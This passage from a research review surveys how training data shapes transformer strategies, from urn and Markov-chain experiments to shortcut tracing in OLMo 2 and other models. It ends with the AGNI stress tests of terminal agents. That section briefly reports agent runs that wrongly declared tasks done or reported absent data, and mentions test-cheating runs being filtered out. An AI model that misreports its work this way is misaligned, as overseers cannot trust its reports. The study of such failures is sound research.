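N* = (C / (γ × (L_G − L_M)))^(1/(1−α)).

This led to a new prediction that the changeover time grows faster than linearly with the number of urns. To test it, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. For smaller numbers of urns, 100,000 steps had been enough. The times did grow faster than linearly, although the last two changeovers came later than the formula predicted. They attribute the delay to their schedule for reducing the size of each training step, whose benefit seemed to fade in very long runs. If the difference in loss became small enough, the changeover might not happen within any realistic amount of training.

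The formula takes both the power law and the preference for simplicity as given. Cagnetta and Christensen complement it with a theory that derives the changeover from the data alone, with no fitted numbers. Suppose there are N training sequences of T balls each. Each urn then contributes about NT/D balls. Estimating the m − 1 free proportions of an urn from b balls costs an extra loss of about (m − 1)/(2b), so for the memorising predictor

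extra loss = D(m − 1) / (2NT).

This becomes small once the total number of balls, NT, is well above D × m. With 512 urns, 32 types of ball and 128 balls per sequence, D × m is 16,384, or 128 sequences' worth of balls. The amount of data needed to learn the generalising rule doesn't depend on the number of urns, so with enough urns, a network can learn that rule first. The small transformers in the experiment followed both predictions closely.

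In this theory, the amount of data needed for memorising grows only in proportion to the number of urns. That doesn't contradict the faster growth found by Wurgaft and colleagues, because they counted training steps on a constant supply of fresh sequences, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen varied the number of different sequences and let each network train until it did best on the old urns.

Studies of other simplified tasks have found similar effects of diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), test error rose as training went on with 10 training tasks, but fell steadily with 100. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the threshold between memorising and generalising remained when the training tasks had more structure, and that it did not depend on the choice of test tasks.

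### Four strategies and the circuits behind them

The urn experiments identify strategies only from a network's predictions, and different internal procedures could produce the same predictions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also looked inside their networks. They used Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one.

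In a chain that usually alternates between A and B, counting single states shows only that A and B are about equally common, while counting pairs shows that B usually follows A. A network can use either kind of count to generalise or to memorise. It generalises by predicting from the current sequence alone, and memorises by working out which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities. This gives four strategies, and Gibson and his co-authors calculated the ideal predictions of each.

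In one experiment, two-layer transformers were trained on different numbers of Markov chains with ten states each. All the networks began by generalising from single states. Those trained on few chains then began memorising, first using single states and gradually using pairs of states. Above a certain number of chains, the networks switched abruptly to generalising from pairs, which is the best strategy for unseen chains.

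To find the circuit behind each strategy, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that generalised from pairs relied on an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. Networks that memorised with pairs had a different circuit, which combined evidence from the whole sequence into a summary of which chain was running. This summary then altered the processing in later layers. Changing the training data therefore changed the procedure itself, not just its settings.

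The experiments point to two thresholds in the number of training chains, with different causes. The generalising circuit takes the same time to form however many chains there are, and below the lower threshold the network memorises the chains before the circuit forms. Somewhat above that threshold, networks generalise for a while and then memorise. The period of generalisation grows as the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold, so halving that distance makes it four times as long. Beyond the upper threshold, the network seems unable to store the chains reliably and keeps generalising. The evidence for the upper threshold is less direct, because no finite training run can show that a network would never memorise.

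If the upper threshold is a storage limit, a larger network could memorise an environment in which a smaller one has to generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a related effect with the urns. Wider networks memorised more and had a lower estimated penalty for complexity.

These experiments all vary the number of tasks, but an environment also includes how often each task occurs. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* varied how much more often some training environments appeared than others. One of its tests reused training environments but reversed the order of the items, so that the network's memory and its current input led to opposite answers. In an ordinary test, either could produce the correct answer, so the reversal shows which one the network relies on.

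### Networks that come to use one reason

The urn and chain tasks have no cues to rank or ignore, so an older experiment is closer to the heuristics that Gigerenzer studied. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (2022), Binz, Gershman and colleagues trained networks to choose between two options described by four numerical cues. Each problem had its own cue weights, which the network had to learn from feedback after each of ten choices. Over many problems, the network became better at learning new ones, which is known as meta-learning.

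They trained networks in three environments. In the first, the cues always came in order of importance, but each could count for or against an option. In the second, every cue counted in favour, but their order carried no information. In the third, the network was given neither the ranking nor the directions. They also penalised networks that needed a long description, to represent limited mental resources.

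With this penalty, networks trained in the ranked environment chose by the top cue alone, and those trained with known cue directions weighted the cues equally. Networks trained without a ranking or known directions used weighted combinations of the cues. This makes sense if learning takes a lot of effort. When every cue counts in favour, a network can add them up without learning anything about the current problem. When only the ranking is known, it can learn just the direction of the top cue.

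Networks trained without the penalty showed only a tendency towards these heuristics, mostly in the first few choices of a problem. Binz and colleagues conclude that explaining heuristics requires both adaptation to the environment and a limit on resources. Simon made the same point with his two blades, and here the experimenters could remove one of them, the limit on resources. People behaved much like the penalised networks. A single-cue rule best described 23 of 28 students who made similar choices with ranked cues.

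### Tasks written by a language model

Binz and his co-authors invented their environments, and real problems may have a different structure. ERMI (ecologically rational meta-learned inference) instead uses a language model to write the training tasks. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) prompted Claude 2 to generate everyday classification problems, such as telling healthy food from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein, and then to fill in the numbers. They trained a small transformer on thousands of the resulting tasks.

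They compared the generated tasks with 28 real data sets. A standard statistical method was about 75% accurate on both, but nearly 100% accurate on conventional synthetic tasks. The generated tasks matched the real ones less closely on sparsity, which measures how far a few cues dominate the rest. Real tasks scored 0.45, generated tasks 0.38 and synthetic tasks 0.32, so the generated tasks were only about halfway between the other two.

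The same kind of network behaved differently when Jagadish and colleagues trained it on the synthetic tasks. They gave both versions a classic test in which people sort shapes by rules of increasing difficulty. For the version trained on generated tasks, the order of difficulty was roughly the same as it is for people. For the version trained on synthetic tasks, a rule that combines two features was as hard as one that requires learning every item separately. This is the kind of failure one would expect from its training environment, because a straight boundary separated the categories in every synthetic task, and no straight boundary can separate them under either of these rules.

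In 2025, *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* extended the method to choices between two options. The study used a language model to write about 7,000 tasks for each of the three environments that Binz and colleagues had used, trained a network on each set, and measured how sparse the networks' cue weights were.

| Training tasks | Sparsity of the network's weights | Strategy, according to the study |
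|---|---|---|
| Cues ranked by importance | 0.34 | one reason |
| Cues all count in favour | 0.07 | equal weights |
| Neither | 0.18 | weighted combination |

The scores differ in the expected direction, but 0.34 is too low to describe the network trained on ranked cues as using "one reason". With four cues, equal weights score 0 and a rule that uses a single cue scores 0.75. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which still give every cue some influence, score 0.38. The network therefore favoured some cues but was far from ignoring the rest. This agrees with the earlier finding that the environment alone produces only a tendency towards heuristics, because ERMI has no penalty for using resources.

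ERMI is meant to explain human behaviour, and uses a language model only as a source of realistic problems. In two earlier experiments where people had to learn about the cues themselves, ERMI explained their choices better than rival models did, and was the best account for an estimated 73% and 63% of participants. Language models used directly as models of human behaviour fitted worse, and the group argues that even a good fit would have explained little, because language models learn from vast and opaque data. The sparsity scores therefore describe small networks trained on tasks from a language model, and don't show which strategy the language model itself would use.

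### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that changing the training data can change the strategy of a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The amount of training also matters, so knowing the data alone would not have been enough to predict what the networks did.

The formulas are much harder to transfer to large language models. Urns are easy to count, but nobody knows how many tasks a collection of web pages contains or where one ends and the next begins. The urns were also equally common in training, while some tasks are very common in text and others almost absent. A large model may have many strategies available for one request, and nobody can write out the ideal predictions of each. Post-training then changes the environment again.

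Even the direction of some effects is uncertain at a larger scale. Larger networks memorised more readily in the urn experiments, but developers usually train larger models on more text, which probably contains a greater variety of tasks. That variety favours generalising, and the small experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

The urn experiments suggest a new reading of some older results. GPT-4 could decode ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 but hardly any others, which is roughly how a memorising predictor would behave if it were trained on three urns. Claude 3 could also decode some of the rarer shifts, as if it had moved part of the way towards generalising. The resemblance is only in behaviour, but a developer could test whether it has the same cause by training two copies of a model on the same number of enciphered messages. One copy would be trained only on shifts of 1, 3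 and 13, and the other on every shift except 12. If the urn results carry over, the second copy should be clearly better at decoding a shift of 12, although neither was trained on it.

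## Tracing a large model's shortcut to its source

Suppose someone asks a language model "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" and it answers France, although Brazil is about fifteen times the size. This example comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). France comes first in the question, and its name appears about three times as often as Brazil's in the training text of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published their data. The model may have chosen the more familiar name, or simply the first one. A preference for first names could come from pretraining, post-training, the network's architecture or chance. A developer needs to know the source, because new post-training data may do little to change a preference that comes from elsewhere.

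Researchers retrain small networks hundreds of times to find where a shortcut came from, but nobody can do that with a leading model. Most of the methods available for large models need less compute but provide less evidence about the source.

### Counting words in the training text

The simplest method is to check whether a model does better on things that its training text mentions more often. McCoy and colleagues did this for ciphers, but had to use a substitute for GPT-4's training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, had the real text. They studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, counted how often each number occurs in its training data, and asked it questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" Their measure was

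performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 78 percentage points. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. With eight examples, the gap disappeared for converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero.

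These gaps are very large, but they have more than one possible cause. People often write round numbers like 10 and 20, which are also easy to multiply by. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

Chan and colleagues used questions that separate frequency from difficulty better. They counted how often OLMo 2's training text had mentioned each country, film or person by the time the developers saved each version of the model. For each version they then fitted an equation to predict which of two names, A or B, the model would choose:

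log odds of choosing A = a + b × log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + c × log(true value of A / true value of B).

A is the name listed first. Since every pair appeared in both orders, the constant a measures a preference for the name listed first or second. The importance of each part is how much accuracy the predictions lose without it.

The largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, answered 18 kinds of question, nine asking for the larger of two things and nine for the smaller. In the earliest saved version, frequency was the best predictor of its answers for 15 of the 18. These included eight of the nine "smaller" questions, where the more familiar name is usually wrong, so early knowledge of sizes alone does not explain the pattern. In later versions, the best predictor tended to become position and then the true values, although some questions skipped a phase.

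Choosing the familiar name is a reasonable rule for someone who knows nothing else, because a country's mentions and its area have a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Gigerenzer and Goldstein relied on the same kind of relation when they had people choose the one city they had heard of. If the question changes from "larger" to "smaller", the rule doesn't serve the new goal.

### Changing the question and keeping the rule

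Someone who can only read a model's answers can still learn a lot by changing the question. Two more questions are enough to distinguish between three explanations for the answer "France".

| Question | Chooses the familiar name | Chooses the first name | Believes France is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| France or Brazil, which is larger? | France | France | France |
| Brazil or France, which is larger? | France | Brazil | France |
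| France or Brazil, which is smaller? | France | France | Brazil |

One pair of countries proves little because a model may combine these rules, but the pattern across many pairs can show which rule dominates.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated this kind of test for school mathematics. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A language model turned the problem into a formula, and a program checked that the formula gave 72. The language model then proposed new numbers, and the program recalculated the answer. The new problem had 30 friends in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36, but took the same steps to solve.

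They began with 1,885 GSM8K problems that the open model GPT-OSS had solved, and kept the 732 altered versions that passed strict checks. GPT-OSS solved 88% of these, DeepSeek-R1 81% and Gemma 4 74%. On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, all three models solved more than 96%.

Barker and colleagues measure each drop from 100%, which gives Gemma 4 a loss of 26 points. That overstates the effect, because only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 problems in the full set, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885. If the 732 are typical of those, the new numbers lowered its score by about 12 points or less. Even GPT-OSS might have missed a few of the original problems on a second attempt. Running all three models on the unaltered 732 would have given a proper baseline.

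The test also doesn't identify the source. The original problems might have been in the model's pretraining or post-training data, or some of the new sums might be harder for it.

### A shortcut based on grammar

Finding the cause of a shortcut requires changing the model's training. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) for a shortcut in which a model answers from a sentence's syntax because syntax and topic were correlated in its training. In their standard example, a model correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical pattern but no meaning.

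The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Each kind of fact in this set had its own sequence of parts of speech, so facts about countries always came in one pattern and facts about genres in another. The sentences used neutral wording that indicated only that two things were associated. The researchers then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject.

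| Test of the 13-billion-parameter model | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |

When the sentence kept its usual pattern, reversing its meaning barely changed the model's accuracy, but changing the pattern cut accuracy by more than half. Random words did stop the model from answering correctly, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical of these results. The experiment shows that fine-tuning data can produce a strong dependence on syntax when each subject has only one pattern, but ordinary data are more varied.

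Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models. On a task about the sentiment of short messages, OLMo 2's accuracy with synonyms was 85% in familiar patterns and 48% in others, and GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%. But they counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. This sorting would produce a gap for any model that is less accurate on some wordings than others. Separately, they call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm whether GPT-4o had trained on these data.

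### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A developer who finds a bias in a finished model will want to know whether fine-tuning introduced it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. Models that share fine-tuning data should have similar biases if those data determine the biases, whereas models with the same pretraining should have similar biases if pretraining does.

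The tests for 32 cognitive biases each compare a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version that contains a misleading element. For example, the neutral version asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the misleading one first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. Each bias gets a score from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic effect.

Whole patterns of bias can be compared with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when the members of a group resemble one another much more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a score of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.01 for random groups. Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, but a score of 0.10 means that even the pretraining groups were far from distinct.

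The results for belief bias, the influence of a model's beliefs on its judgement of logically valid arguments, suggest that a bias can have more than one source. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to zero. After their developers fine-tuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo versions stayed negative and most of the T5 versions stayed positive. The bias appeared after fine-tuning, but something in the pretrained model determined its direction.

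Some biases were near zero with one fine-tuning seed and much stronger with another. Even when averaged over three seeds, bias scores had a correlation of only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned versions, partly because Itzhak and colleagues used a training method that needs less compute. A bias found in one fine-tuned model may therefore result from chance in that run, like the differences among the 100 copies of BERT on swapped sentences. The seeds varied only the fine-tuning, so the experiment can't measure how much chance in pretraining matters.

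"Pretraining" here covers everything settled before fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. Llama 2 and Mistral, two 7-billion-parameter models with much more similar designs, also grouped by starting point. This result makes architecture less likely to be the whole explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

### Matching answers to documents

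If an answer depends on pretraining text, it may be possible to find the documents responsible. As a first step, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 on multiple-choice questions generated from documents in its training data, and on others generated from events after March 2025, which the data could not have covered. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80% to 83% of the questions from its training data and 44% of those about the later events.

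The real gap is probably smaller, because Ye and colleagues removed every unseen question that any of three OLMo 2 models got right even once in 11 open-ended attempts. They did this to exclude anything the models might already have known, but they acknowledge that it favours questions the models get wrong.

They also asked the models to judge their own answers, and report that these judgements were reliable on seen material but no better than chance on unseen material. A much simpler rule explains most of this.

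| Model and questions | Accuracy of its self-judgements | Accuracy if it approved every answer | Accuracy if it rejected every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, seen (academic) | 84% | 83% | 17% |
| 32 billion parameters, unseen (news quiz) | 55% | 44% | 56% |
| 7 billion parameters, seen (academic) | 28% | 76% | 24% |
| 7 billion parameters, unseen (news quiz) | 61% | 34% | 66% |

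On seen questions, the larger model did about as well as it would have by approving everything. The smaller model's scores on both seen and unseen questions were close to those of a model that rejects everything. The judgements may well reflect some real self-knowledge, but a difference between seen and unseen questions is not enough to show it.

Matching documents in this way shows which text the model saw in training, but it is no stronger evidence of a cause than counting words. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a particular document had been missing from training, without retraining the model for every document. They suit answers that depend on a few documents, such as an obscure fact. But a preference for the first of two names probably draws on millions of documents, each with a tiny influence, so a list of the most influential ones might reveal very little.

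### Retraining on an altered corpus

Retraining avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides what differs between two models. Chan and colleagues trained networks with 163 million parameters from scratch on 1.1 billion tokens, mostly natural text from the OLMo 2 data. They varied the share of sentences that correctly compared two countries' areas, and trained each version with three random seeds.

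| Share of comparison sentences | What best predicted the network's choices as training went on |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | frequency, then position, then true area |
| 1% | frequency, then true area, with no position phase |

With comparison sentences at 0.1%, true area began to matter after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1% it began to do so within the first 1,000. The early frequency phase was the same in every version, so the share of comparison sentences did not affect it, but the distribution of country names did. In natural text, a few countries get most of the mentions. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker, and it almost disappeared when they also evened out the mentions in the comparison sentences.

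This is the best evidence in these studies that pretraining data cause a particular shortcut, but it has gaps. Text chosen to mention Madagascar as often as the United States also covers different subjects, which could have had its own effect. The main runs also tested the networks on the same countries they had trained on, so a network that had memorised which of two countries is larger would look the same as one that compared their areas.

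The networks were also tiny by current standards. The larger OLMo 2 models went through the same phases in the same order, but Chan and colleagues did not alter those models' data and say they cannot establish a cause at that scale. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a way to get closer to establishing one, by inserting artificial tasks into the 210 billion tokens that two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models read first, in the same order. To keep the inserted tasks about as common as natural ones, the paper estimates how often text calls for a similar skill, such as continuing "it has increased from 40 to" with a larger number.

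### The argument from architecture

A preference for the first name might not need an explanation from training data. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that order effects follow from how language models process text, whatever they were trained on. Most current models use causal masking, which lets each token draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The first token can therefore influence how the model processes every token after it.

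Take a text of four tokens, and suppose that each one divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the fourth's:

attention to the first token = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08.

The last token receives only 1/4. In longer texts the difference between first and last grows with the logarithm of the length.

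Wu and colleagues derive from this a theorem that primacy bias is unavoidable. Its formal statement is weaker than the name suggests: if such a model's output depends on both the content and the position of tokens, reordering some input changes the probability of some output. Any competent model meets that condition, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" should lead to different continuations. The theorem doesn't show that a model will favour the first item in a list, or that the effect will be large enough to notice.

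The argument that masking favors early tokens also has a gap. The proof cancels the attention that two positions receive from all later tokens, as though the amounts were always equal. But networks learn where to direct attention, so the advantage depends on training. If the third and fourth tokens both attend almost entirely to the third, the third receives nearly 2 units of attention, and the first may receive little more than the 1 unit it gives itself.

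Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, by placing an irrelevant number at different points in an eight-sentence text before asking for an estimate. The number tended to have less influence the later it appeared, and a declining curve explained 89% of the variation in its influence. This fits their theory, but the models could also have picked up some of this tendency from human writing, which all of them had learned from. In the researchers' experiment with 289 people, an irrelevant number had more influence when it came before the background information than after it. Separating the two explanations would require training models on the same text with and without causal masking.

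The retrained networks of Chan and colleagues provide a partial test, because they all had the same architecture. They ended up choosing by position when their training data contained few comparison sentences, but not when it contained 1%. A tiny order effect, which is all the theorem requires, could have remained, but the training data determined whether it was strong enough to control the answer. Architecture still matters if the term includes model size. The OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing countries by position, while those with 13 and 32 billion did.

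The third theorem of Wu and colleagues is the most practical for users. Averaging a model's answers over every order of the options removes the order effect, but ten options have 3,628,800 orders. Averaging over 100 random orders leaves a typical error of at most 0.05 in each probability. Two options have only two orders, so removing the effect from a question about France and Brazil takes one extra query.

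### Finding the components that carry the rule

These methods all infer a model's rule from its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the rule inside four open models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They gave each model an arithmetic problem such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with its activity during a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. If replacing a component's activity changes the answer a lot, that component must take part in the calculation.

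About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. One neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Many of these small contributions add up to a specific answer, such as 158, that no single neuron identifies. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". In Gigerenzer's terms, it resembles tallying more than take-the-best, because it combines many weak cues instead of relying on one.

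The model's accuracy was 95% before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered it by an average of 29 points on sums that fit the pattern, and by less on other sums. The remaining patterns presumably kept the rest of the answers right. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, although the group had expected it to fail on sums that too few neurons covered. On the sums it got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

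Knowing the rule doesn't explain why the model learned it. Nikankin and colleagues partly addressed this question by examining versions of another model, Pythia, saved during training. The same mechanism explained most of Pythia's arithmetic as soon as the model could do sums reasonably well, so the mechanism had not replaced an earlier method. This result shows when the rule appeared, but not what in the data or design favoured it.

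One possible source of the shortcut is how a model splits numbers into tokens. All four models store a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides its digits, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens might work differently. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) reports that when only the tokenization changed, a network typically needed 205 million tokens of training to reach 90% accuracy in arithmetic with whole-number tokens, but 31 million with single-digit tokens. Someone who had looked only at the training text might have attributed the slower learning to a lack of arithmetic examples.

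Other researchers use probes, small classifiers used to detect information in a model's internal activity. Ye and colleagues report that probes scored 84% on rare facts, while the models' own answers scored 54%. A probe can show that information is present, but the model may not use it. Switching off components is a better test of whether it does. The strongest evidence would combine this test with retraining, as Gibson and colleagues did for small networks when they altered the data and saw a different circuit form.

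### What each method can establish

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting terms in training text (Razeghi and colleagues; Chan and colleagues) | Accuracy or choices follow frequency | Whether frequency is the cause | Training data |
| Changing surface features (Barker and colleagues) | Answers depend on something that should not matter | Whether the dependence comes from data, design or chance | Neither data nor weights |
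| Swapping fine-tuning data (Itzhak and colleagues) | How much a bias follows the pretrained model or the fine-tuning | Which part of pretraining matters: text, architecture or size | Weights and fine-tuning data |
| Matching answers to documents (Ye and colleagues) | Whether the model met the material in training | Whether those documents produced the answer | Training data; also weights to estimate influence |
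| Retraining on an altered corpus (Chan and colleagues) | A change in the data causes a change in the rule | Whether the result holds for much larger models | Training data and the means to train a new model |
| Switching off internal components (Nikankin and colleagues) | Which components carry the rule | Why training produced them | Weights |

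## Testing agents by breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Most methods for tracing a shortcut to its source need a model's training data or weights. A developer who only wants to know whether an agent depends on something can remove it and see whether the agent still succeeds. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* with agents that type commands in a terminal to read files, run programs and install software.

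In the researchers' standard example, an agent has to save a file in a directory called /workspace. The agent writes the file there straight away, which works as long as the directory accepts new files, but nothing in the task guarantees this. The researchers then make the directory read-only without telling the agent. Writing the file straight away now fails, but the agent can still complete the task by restoring write access first.

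### How AGNI builds a test

Many changes of this kind would make poor tests. A read-only /workspace doesn't affect an agent that saves its work elsewhere, and a more drastic change might make the task impossible. Singh and colleagues therefore built a pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), that starts from successful runs. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every step that needs a language model.

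1. Collect successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts each original task eight times, and AGNI drops the task if no attempt passes its automatic tests.
2. Extract the assumptions. GPT-5.5 reads the runs and a reference solution, and lists what they took for granted that the instructions did not guarantee.
3. Break one assumption. GPT-5.5 proposes changes to the environment, and then builds the more promising ones. The instructions and the criterion for success stay the same.
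4. Check the changed task. AGNI keeps it only if the reference solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 passes at least once in eight new attempts. It rejects the task if any run passed without adapting or tried to cheat the tests.

The changes affect what the agent finds, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the software behaves. In one task, an agent has to count the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts an extra zero byte between the letters, so the usual search command returns a count of zero and no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

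Another task closely resembles the case of the agent that moves on whenever a tool prints "done". The agent has to restore an updated biography to a website using Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. In the changed environment, Git reuses an old decision to keep the outdated biography and marks the conflict between the two versions as resolved. In two runs, the model Kimi-2.6 read the biography and recognised that Git had kept the old text. It retrieved the new text in one run, but in the other it accepted Git's "resolved" status and declared the job finished.

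### Measuring the loss

Singh and colleagues use pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, to define three measures:

adaptation gap = pass@1 on the original tasks − pass@1 on the changed tasks

disclosure gain = pass@1 on the changed tasks with the change disclosed − pass@1 on the changed tasks

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Disclosing a change means adding a note to the instructions that describes the change but doesn't say how to handle it. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed tasks without the note, and 80% of them with it. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 20 points, and its recovery fraction is two-thirds.

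They tested seven models on 345 pairs of tasks: 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Each model attempted each task five times. The table gives pass@1, in per cent, on the original and changed tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
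| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection, and some pairs of models switched order. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini was slightly ahead of Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but almost 13 points behind on the changed ones, and GPT-OSS-120B went from beating Grok-4.20 to losing to it. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 also swapped places on TB-2. A developer who chose between these models by their scores on the original tasks could pick the one that performs worse when conditions change unexpectedly.

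The gap alone can be misleading, because a model that seldom succeeds can only have a small gap. On TB-2, Mistral-Large-3's gap is 14 points, about half of GPT-5.4-mini's 29. But Mistral-Large-3 lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost less than 40%.

These gaps also don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. AGNI discards every change that leaves the reference solution working, so some loss is built into the test. The group then chose the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, which they judged partly by how much each change had hurt GPT-5.4-mini. If changes that hurt this model badly were rare among the candidates, the final sets may contain too many of them, which would exaggerate its fall behind Kimi-2.6. (The reversal between GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 is less open to this objection, but it occurred in only one collection.)

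GPT-5.5 is also unusual because it both built the tests and took them. The changes target assumptions from its own runs, which should put it at a disadvantage, but AGNI kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 could sometimes solve. The changes did affect the other models. Across the three collections, each model used the changed part of the environment in 91% to 99% of its runs on changed tasks.

Agents might do worse on a changed task because it is harder, or because the change surprises them. Telling them about the change in a note helps separate these effects, because they still have to work around the obstacle. On Endless Terminals, the note recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models, so most of the loss came from not knowing about the change in advance. But the note also gives the agent a diagnosis, so this result can't show whether agents without it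 failed to notice the problem or failed to work out its cause.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

To find out where agents went wrong on the changed Endless Terminals tasks, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' runs. An agent recognises a change when it treats something as unexpected, diagnoses the change when it identifies the cause well enough to respond, and revises its strategy when a new approach gets past the obstacle.

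| Share of runs that reached each stage | Recognised | Diagnosed | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

Grok and GPT-5.5 recognised the change about equally often. Grok fell behind mainly because, after recognising that something was wrong, it less often found out what it was. It also repeated a failed approach in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

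The "revised" label counts only successful revisions, so Grok may have tried new approaches in more than 47.1% of runs. GPT-5.5 also ran at high reasoning effort, while Grok ran with reasoning switched off. Lack of reasoning can't fully explain poor adaptation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and had the smallest gap on these tasks. The language model that assigned the labels was given information about what had changed and whether each run had passed, which could have influenced its judgement despite instructions to rely on visible evidence.

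Even so, the labels fit the scores well. If every agent runs into the obstacle, and an agent that gets past it does as well as on the original task, then

adaptation gap = original pass@1 × (1 − share of runs revised).

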